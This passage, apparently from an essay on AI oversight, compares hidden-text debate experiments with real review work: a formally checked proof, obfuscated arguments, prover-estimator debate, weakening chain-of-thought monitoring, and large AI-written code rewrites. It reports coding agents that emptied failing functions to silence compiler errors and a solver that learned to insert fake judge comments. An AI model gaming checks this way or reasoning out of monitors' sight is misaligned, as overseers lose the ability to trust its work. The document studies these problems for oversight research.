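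The problem is whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, here the simplest infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles. Does every bounded operator, meaning one that never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor, map some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself? The answer is no, and Claude's proof constructs an operator with no such subspace.

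The proof takes up five pages, which Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, sets against a century of research. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) lists the paper's source file at about 22,000 characters, including formatting. At six characters per word and 240 words a minute, that is

22,064 ÷ 6 ÷ 240 ≈ 15 minutes

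of reading, after which most people would have no idea whether the proof was right. Experts can be wrong about this problem too. In 2023, two mathematicians posted papers that gave the opposite answer. One of them was Per Enflo, who had himself built an operator of the required kind for Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s.

So a text can be long and easy or short and hard, and what helps with one may do nothing for the other.

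| What the judge could try | Million-word archive | Five-page proof |
|---|---|---|
| More time | 69 hours is enough | Perhaps years of study first |
| More people | 69 people need an hour each | No help unless some of them know the mathematics |
| A search function | Finds "dog", though perhaps not "spaniel" | Little to search for |
| Someone to point out the decisive line | Settles the matter if there is a dog | Little help to a judge who can't follow the line |
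| A proof checker | No use | Confirms every step |

Proof checkers are programs that test each logical step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Go Check Yourself* rebuilt the formal version of Claude's proof, 3,753 lines of Lean, and three separate checkers accepted it. A judge can therefore trust the proof without understanding it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

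Checking the statement takes some mathematics. If it left out the word "closed", the problem would be much easier and the answer would change, because for any nonzero vector x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form a subspace that the operator T maps into itself, and this subspace can't fill the whole space. If the statement said "Banach" instead of "Hilbert", Claude would have proved something mathematicians have known since the 1980s. Go Check Yourself looked for both mistakes and found neither.

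A proof checker can settle few of the questions that worry people about superhuman AI. A judge who has ten minutes to assess a policy report can neither read all the evidence nor learn the economics, and must decide from what the debaters report. A defender of long texts could rightly say that the gap in reading and the gap in ability put the judge in the same position until a debater produces the decisive evidence. A judge who then sees the letter about the spaniel knows the answer, but one who sees the crucial line of a proof may be no better off, like the AI judges that got logic puzzles wrong after the honest debater had explained the flaw.

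### Evidence that nobody can quote

A claim about a novel is true or false because of words that anybody can look up, but much expert knowledge has no such record. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report on experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They distinguish between knowledge that comes from reasoning step by step and knowledge that comes from learning patterns in data, and debate mainly tests the first kind.

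They argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of rashes may be right to think that a particular rash is harmless without being able to give the patient reasons the patient could check.

Even physics, which has plenty of textbooks, caused difficulties. In one partly written argument about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost at one step because the person who wrote it hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available. The debater would have had to rebuild that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

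Texts can reproduce some of this. No single line of *Inheritance* says that the ghost Clover is benevolent, but readers conclude it from many scenes. An experimenter could ask only questions of this kind and use agreement among readers as the answer key. But the experimenter can still give the judge the book that all those readers' impressions came from. The dermatologist's impressions came from patients who are no longer there to examine, and a model's come from its training data through a process that doesn't record which examples mattered.

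A judge could also rely on a track record. If the dermatologist has been right about the last 500 rashes, the patient doesn't need an argument about this one. Barnes and Christiano reach a similar conclusion about AI, that people need grounds to trust what the model has learned in general when arguments can't justify a decision. Track records work best when outcomes are known quickly and the next case resembles the previous ones. A superhuman system's advice on a new technology might satisfy neither condition.

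### Concepts the judge doesn't have

Judges in hidden-text experiments don't know the story, but they know what masters, captives and bounty hunters are. A superhuman argument might depend on concepts that no judge has. Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on a system's answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct. *Estamos cerca que la IA resuelva un problema* (Pastor, 2026) reports that some mathematicians expect this to become impossible in some cases, and think AI is close to solving a problem in a way that humans can't explain.

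Simplifying an argument doesn't necessarily help a reader judge whether it is right. Go Check Yourself includes a children's version of Claude's result, in which a rule made of stacked, shifting blocks twists everything enough to miss every smaller slice of the space. It gives a fair idea of what Claude proved. But somebody could write an equally clear children's version of the 2023 papers, and a reader who had only the two versions couldn't tell which to believe.

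Claude's proof isn't an example of an argument beyond human concepts, however. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of it within days. People can learn new concepts, and in mathematics every concept has a definition in terms of simpler ones, down to a few axioms. Go Check Yourself followed these definitions all the way down and counted 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items on which the formal result rests. Most must come from Lean's existing library, since the new part is only 3,753 lines long. A person who spent one minute on each would need

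55,855 ÷ 60 ≈ 931 hours,

or 23 working weeks.

Perhaps the best reason to use long texts is that a hard argument can be turned into a long one. A judge who lacks a concept can replace it with its definition, and the definition with simpler definitions, until a short argument they can't follow becomes a very long one in which they can follow every line. A method that works for very long texts might then work for hard arguments too.

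Breaking an argument into simpler parts has two problems. First, many concepts outside mathematics don't reduce to simpler ones. According to Barnes and Christiano, an expert may trust a concept because of experience and an intuitive sense of how to use it. Second, an argument with 55,855 parts could easily contain a mistake.

### Errors that neither side can find

In a debate, an opponent's silence is good evidence that an argument is sound only if the opponent would have found any flaw in it. A debater may know that the other side's argument is wrong somewhere but be unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

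Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that the number is prime picks some value X and says:

1. The number has no prime factor below X.
2. The number has no prime factor above X.

Together, these claims imply that the number is prime. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of them is false, but may not know which. Anyone who could always tell could find the factors by repeatedly halving the range. If the judge picks one claim to examine, the dishonest debater can split its range in two, and then split one of those. The judge will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor.

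The honest debater can defend the test with a proof, but the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake they can't locate, which is what the honest debater says about the dishonest debater's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause much trouble, since a judge could probably learn that mistakes are much harder to find in one kind of argument than in the other. They were more worried by their physics debates. For every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build a false argument that looked like an honest one. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports their answer, then defends it with further claims chosen in the same way. Eventually the debater has made many plausible claims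 and doesn't know which ones are false.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, as they would if the whole argument were sound. To be 90% sure of all 1,000 steps, a judge needs to be about 99.99% sure of each one, because 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

People can't judge claims as finely as some arguments require. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

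A short story rarely causes this problem, since a debater can reread all of it to find the mistake, but a long novel might. Suppose the last chapter proves that the butler is innocent, and a debater presents a 1,000-step reconstruction of the crime that makes him guilty. The honest debater knows that a step must be wrong. An experimenter could limit how much of the novel the debaters may reread, so that neither could find the false step, and test whether judges are fooled. But the only difficulty here is the reading, and a debater with no limit could check all 1,000 steps against the text. By contrast, nobody knows an efficient way to factor a number like RSA-2048, however long they look at it.

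### Betting on the error instead of finding it

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

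Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has named its direction correctly. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses points. Suppose she claims that a large number is prime because it has no factor in any of four ranges. Bob knows from the fast test that one of the ranges contains a factor, but not which. He therefore gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the factor either and always says that Bob is too low, then on average she earns

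¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

Alice could profit only by knowing something that Bob doesn't. If she is telling the truth and Bob gives false estimates, his estimates must eventually conflict with the human's verdict. Because the stakes rise each round, what she gains at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to almost no gain on average without much more computation than she uses. Their protocol accepts correct arguments only under some demanding conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Her argument must also be stable, which means that for some modest number ρ,

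chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim has the wrong answer. In the earlier example, where two thirds of the papers support a claim, Alice's argument from the majority has ρ = 4 however many papers there are. If an argument fails whenever any one of its subclaims is false, ρ is the number of subclaims.

Long proofs are therefore a bad case. Suppose Alice splits a proof of 1,024 steps in half, then splits one of the halves, and so on ten times until a single step remains. Each split has ρ = 2. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only

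1 ÷ 2¹¹ = 1/2,048,

where a single verdict in the last round can be worth up to one point. Since Bob needs more computation to make his estimates more precise, checking all 1,024 steps would probably be cheaper.

Each step must also have few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and over a billion for ten. The bound is only an upper limit, but its rapid growth is awkward because arguments that can still hold despite a few errors usually draw on many pieces of evidence.

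If Alice can't find a stable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, but it means a judge could miss a correct warning because the argument for it was unstable.

Their own work shows how easily errors stay hidden. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

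### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Supervisors can at least read an obfuscated argument. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors read this chain of thought to see what a model is doing. But models can also do some reasoning internally, without writing it down.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this kind of supervision relies on to catch bad behaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems from this work that would take a strong competition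 student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they still expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

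According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the gains in ability since GPT-4 came from reasoning that models wrote out. The length of task that models could do without writing out their reasoning was also growing, but its doubling time was about twice the 182 days estimated earlier for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood's analysis predates GPT-6 Astra.

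This may not count against hidden-text experiments. Their judges don't see how a debater chose which passage to quote, but they can still judge whether it supports the answer. Likewise, if a superhuman model can give a checkable argument for its conclusion, a judge can ignore how the model reached it. Barnes and Christiano note that even honest debaters may have to replace the intuitions they actually used with an argument the judge can follow. But then a judge can't dismiss an argument just because it differs from the debater's real reasons. And if a model has no checkable argument for a conclusion it reached silently, the judge has nothing to examine.

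### What hiding a text can isolate

The general defence of hidden-text experiments is that they isolate one part of the problem, how much of the text people can see, and control it exactly. An experimenter can randomly assign people to see none, a quarter, half or all of a story before the same debate. The groups will have similar abilities on average, so if one does worse than another, the missing pages are the likely cause.

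We can't adjust skill like this, for example by temporarily removing half of a mathematician's knowledge of Hilbert spaces. We can compare mathematicians with other people, but the groups will also differ in confidence and in practice at spotting bad arguments. Replacing a strong AI judge with a weak one also changes many things at once.

Hidden-text experiments are therefore good for testing whether verified quotes matter more than arguments, or how quickly accuracy falls as the judge sees less. They should also expose weak methods. A judge who understands the subject and sees genuine quotations is in about the best position that a supervisor of a superhuman system could hope for, so a method that fails even then is unlikely to work in harder conditions. The exceptions are failures caused by the hiding itself. For example, a debater without verified quotes can make up what a hidden story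 says, but can't do the same with a maths problem that the judge can see.

A success is harder to carry over, because the two gaps may multiply. Suppose a debate raises the chance that the judge sees the decisive evidence from 10% to 80%. If the judge always understands it, the chance of both seeing and understanding it rises by 70 percentage points. If the judge understands it only one time in five, the increase is

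0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 14 percentage points.

The debate passes on just as much evidence in both cases, and an experiment with short stories would measure only the first.

An experiment could test whether real judges behave like this by recruiting people with and without training in a technical subject and hiding a long text on that subject from half of each group. Among the people who can't see the text, debate might help the untrained almost as much as the trained. If it helped only the trained, the good results with stories would be due largely to nearly everyone being able to understand a story.

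## In which real tasks is length itself the overseer's difficulty?

Some supervisors already have more text to check than they can read, even though all of it is available to them and they could understand any page. For them, length is the actual problem rather than a stand-in for another one. The clearest cases come from software, where AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running programs) now write code faster than people can read it.

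### Code that nobody has read in full

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer and up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Eleven days later, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million. If a reviewer spent five seconds on each line, which is fast for careful work, reading it would take

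1,009,272 × 5 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1,402 hours,

or 35 working weeks. To keep up, Bun would have needed 16 people reading for eight hours on each of the 11 days.

Sumner relied on several partial checks instead.

| Check | What it covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Many memory errors that Zig allows | Valid code that does the wrong thing, and the 4% of the code where Rust's safety rules are relaxed |
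| Bun's existing tests | About 60,000 tests on each main platform | Anything that no test tries |
| At least two Claude reviewers per change | Every line | Code that looks right and isn't |
| Sumner | The translation guides, the agents' output and "a lot of the code" | Mistakes in the rest |

The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they ran on the new code without changes. Sumner merged the code only after all the tests had passed, and checked that none had been skipped.

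The Claude reviewers worked separately from the copy that wrote the code and didn't see its reasoning. They were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found that the new code passed memory to another library, which would still be using it later, and then freed it immediately. The library would have kept using the freed memory and then freed it again. The compiler had accepted the code, and Sumner says it looked plausible.

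Even so, 19 bugs that weren't in the old version are known to have got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Zig that instruction always runs, but in the Rust version it ran only during testing and was left out of the release for users. The translation would have looked faithful to someone comparing the two files line by line.

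In another case, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests, asking why the old code had so many bugs if they were good enough to catch everything. Sumner's figures support the objection, since the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one that the tests had evidently missed. The tests are better evidence for a narrower claim, that the new code does what the old code did in the cases they cover. Kelley also calls the million lines unreviewed, which is true only if reviews by other copies of Claude don't count.

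Reviewing continued after the merge. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted the open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) from Bun's automated account. There were 1,277 on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, so the backlog grew by about 67 a day. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each would have to work almost 17 hours a day to stop it growing. Some of these changes didn't involve Rust, and the project may never need many of them.

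GitHub took a slower approach when it rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the new code has more than 800,000 lines, and the team replaced one component per pull request while shipping 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) puts the work at about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. That is an average of

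800,000 ÷ 128 = 6,250 lines

per pull request, or nearly nine hours of reading at five seconds a line. Two people reading full-time could just about have kept up with the whole project. But Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that no human read all of the code, although Toub's teammates reviewed the work.

Smaller pieces do make it easier to find the cause when something breaks, because users run each new component before the next one arrives. The review screen is a lesser obstacle. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt its review screen so that it could quickly open a million-line pull request with hundreds of comments. A reviewer still needs a long time to read one.

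Both projects could check the new program against the old one. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss the parts of an old system's behaviour that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the main part in about a week. Showing that it matched the old one was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic used the old version to check the new one, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that this took months.

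This kind of comparison reveals quirks nobody remembered, if someone's request triggers them. It doesn't show whether the old behaviour was right, and it can't be used on a new program, which has no older version to compare against.

### Records of what an agent did

A reviewer may also need to know how an agent reached its result, for instance to find out why a task failed. Agents record every action and what it returned, and these records get long. OpenAI says its coding agent Codex regularly works on a single task for more than six hours, often while people are asleep.

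Even ordinary records take a while to review. In *Beyond Final Answers*, a 2026 study of agents in industrial workflows, people spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each of some 225 records, or 30 to 45 hours to read them all once. Every record came with a model's opinion on whether and where the agent had made something up. This probably saved time, but when people agreed with the model, they may have been following it.

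*LongRCA Bench* (2026) gives a better idea of how reliable people are. Twenty-two computer science graduate students read records of failed tasks and marked the step that caused each failure. The researchers could compare at least two people's answers for 294 of the records, for a total of 310 pairs.

| How closely two reviewers agreed | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same agent or component responsible | 66.1% |
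| Within five steps of each other | 50.3% |
| Exactly the same step | 40.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but it limits how accurate the reviewers can have been. If each record has one correct step and reviewers find it independently with probability p, both will find it at least p² of the time. So

p ≤ √0.403 ≈ 63%.

Some of the disagreement may come from failures with no single cause, and the researchers later removed 60 of 1,200 records because they were ambiguous or poorly labeled. But trained people with the complete record often pointed to quite different parts of it.

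Models also have trouble finding errors in long records. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that existing methods for finding the critical error were right 35% to 50% of the time on short records and less than 15% of the time on long ones. Its own method, which ties each suspected error to evidence and uses the state of the task to rule out candidates, stayed above 20% on the longest records. Part of the drop occurs because a longer record has more steps to choose from, rather than because it is harder to read. A random guess is right one time in ten with ten steps and one time in 200 with 200. Even so, a reviewer that is wrong about four times out of five is of little use without a second check.

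### Summaries as a way in

One remedy is to give reviewers a summary and let them check the original wherever they have doubts, as Wu and colleagues had wanted to do for books. The students in the *LongRCA Bench* study did roughly this, using factual summaries of each part of a record written by the model DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview. The summaries gave no opinion about the cause of the failure, and the students had to support their answers with evidence from the original.

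These rules should catch a summary that repeats an earlier mistake, but not one that leaves out the step where an agent misread a date. Since every reviewer had the summaries, we can't tell from the 40% agreement whether the summaries helped. Giving them to a random half of the reviewers would show whether they help, and whether people who read the same summary also make the same mistakes.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) sends human reviewers only the disputed part of a case. They get a packet with the relevant rule, the turns in question, the state of the system before and after, and the labels and confidence of two model judges. A case goes to a person when, for example, the judges disagree or one of them isn't confident. This could cut an hour of reading to a few minutes. But if both judges confidently make the same mistake, that alone won't send the case to a person. Seeing the judges' labels alongside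 the evidence may also sway the reviewer's verdict.

### Contracts and research reports

GPT-5.6 Sol gave a perfect answer only about half the time on LOONG's questions about legal cases, financial reports and academic papers. Omissions in an answer take far longer to find than errors, as they do in summaries of novels.

Suppose a law firm asks a model which of 2,000 contracts let the other side cancel without notice, and the model lists 40. If each contract has 5,000 words, a lawyer reading at 240 words a minute needs

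40 × 5,000 ÷ 240 ÷ 60 ≈ 14 hours

to read all 40, and much less if the model quotes the clause in each. Reading the other 1,960 to see whether the model missed any would take 681 hours.

The lawyer could read a random sample of 300 of them, which takes 104 hours. If 1% of the unlisted contracts had such a clause, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the model missed fewer than one in a hundred. But one in a hundred is about 20 contracts, and the client may care a great deal about missing even one. This inference also assumes that the lawyer never overlooks the clause, which is optimistic after a hundred hours of reading contracts. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full text of a short article still missed about a quarter of the wrong answers.

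Research reports add another difficulty because their evidence is on other people's websites. *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests models on long web searches, includes an audit in which people compare answers with the pages the model cited. One reviewer checks 200 responses containing 946 groups of answers, then reads the records of 100 searches, which total 2,642 rounds. At five minutes per group, checking the answers alone would take about 79 hours. A second reviewer repeats only a fifth of the work.

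The reviewers open the cited pages at the time of the audit, and the researchers warn that a page may have changed since the model saw it. A claim that the page supported then may look unsupported now, or the reverse. The judge in a hidden-text experiment doesn't have this problem, because everyone works from the same copy of the story.

### When the judge can read everything too

A model with a context window large enough for the whole text can do the reviewing instead. This removes the judge's information gap and spares people the tedium, since the model can read a hundred contracts in minutes. But it may still read badly. *LongNovel* found that two of three leading models became worse at spotting false statements in summaries of long fiction as the text grew.

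*AgentHorizon* (2026) looked at why model judges get long records of agents using computers wrong. It concentrated on near misses, where the agent had done almost what the user asked. Judges had to find the relevant evidence and then work out what it implied for the user's request, and both steps affected their accuracy. Extra tools for looking through the record helped some judges and made no difference to others.

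A model judge may also share the blind spots of the model it is checking. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the bugs in a program and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If two reviewers each miss 20% of the bugs in a program with 1,000, they leave 40 when their misses are independent and 200 when they always miss the same ones. Two copies of one model with the same instructions are probably closer to missing the same ones, although giving the reviewer separate instructions to look for faults should help. In the Bun project, the 19 known bugs evidently got past both the copy that wrote the code and the copies that reviewed it. Sumner also had to step in when some agents "fixed" compiler errors by emptying the functions that caused them and adding long comments to explain why. The problem stopped within hours of a new rule that reviewers must reject any workaround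 that needed a paragraph of justification.

Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, compared three model judges with people on 400 items. Their agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.81, and a majority vote raised it only to 0.84. All three judges were slightly more lenient than people, and no vote among them can correct a leniency they all share. The researchers had expected this, because the judging criteria rewarded well-formed answers and overlooked small factual errors. It didn't affect the ranking of the agents, which came out the same whoever judged. For somebody deciding whether to accept one particular piece of work, though, the errors that lenient judges let through are the ones that matter. (These items weren't especially long, so the figures say nothing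 about how leniency changes with length.)

Errors in judging matter more when the verdicts feed into training. Developers often use a reward model, whose scores replace human ratings. *AgentHorizon* notes that a judge who rejects successful work removes good examples from the training data, while one who accepts failures adds bad ones. If long records are harder to judge, both errors will be most common in the long tasks for which people most need a substitute for human ratings. Training can also make the problem of accepting failures worse over time, as it did when Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge.

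Companies are nevertheless giving AI agents part of the decision to approve code changes. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) describes agents that review, fix and approve pull requests under policies set by each team. Team members then supervise the policy and the code they choose to sample, and may never see most of the code.

### What carries over from hidden stories

Judges usually went wrong because nobody had shown them the decisive passage, and this is the finding that carries over most directly. A reviewer with a million lines of code or a six-hour record depends just as heavily on somebody else's choice of what to look at. The warning about one-sided arguments also applies, because an agent's report on its own work resembles consultancy. But the agent usually isn't trying to defend a wrong answer, so the results with consultants probably overstate how often such reports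 mislead.

The figures for the gap recovered don't carry over to real tasks, because their baseline is a judge who has seen none of the text. A real reviewer can open the text, search it and, if it is a program, run it. A debate should count as helping only if the reviewer does better with it than they would have done without it in the same time. The early experiments by Parrish and colleagues may be a better guide here, since their judges could look at the story, and they found no clear benefit from arguments.

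The longer a text is, the smaller the share of it a reviewer can read in a fixed time. Judges in Parrish's first experiment had 90 seconds, enough to read about 360 words, or 7% of a 5,000-word story. A reviewer who spends eight hours on the Bun rewrite, at five seconds a line, gets through 5,760 lines, or 0.6% of it. That reviewer sees almost none of the text but can choose which part to read. Verified quotes matter less here, because anyone who doubts a quotation can look it up. The reviewer instead needs a debate to give reasons for opening one file rather than another. Hidden-text experiments can't measure whether it does, because their judges can't open the text.
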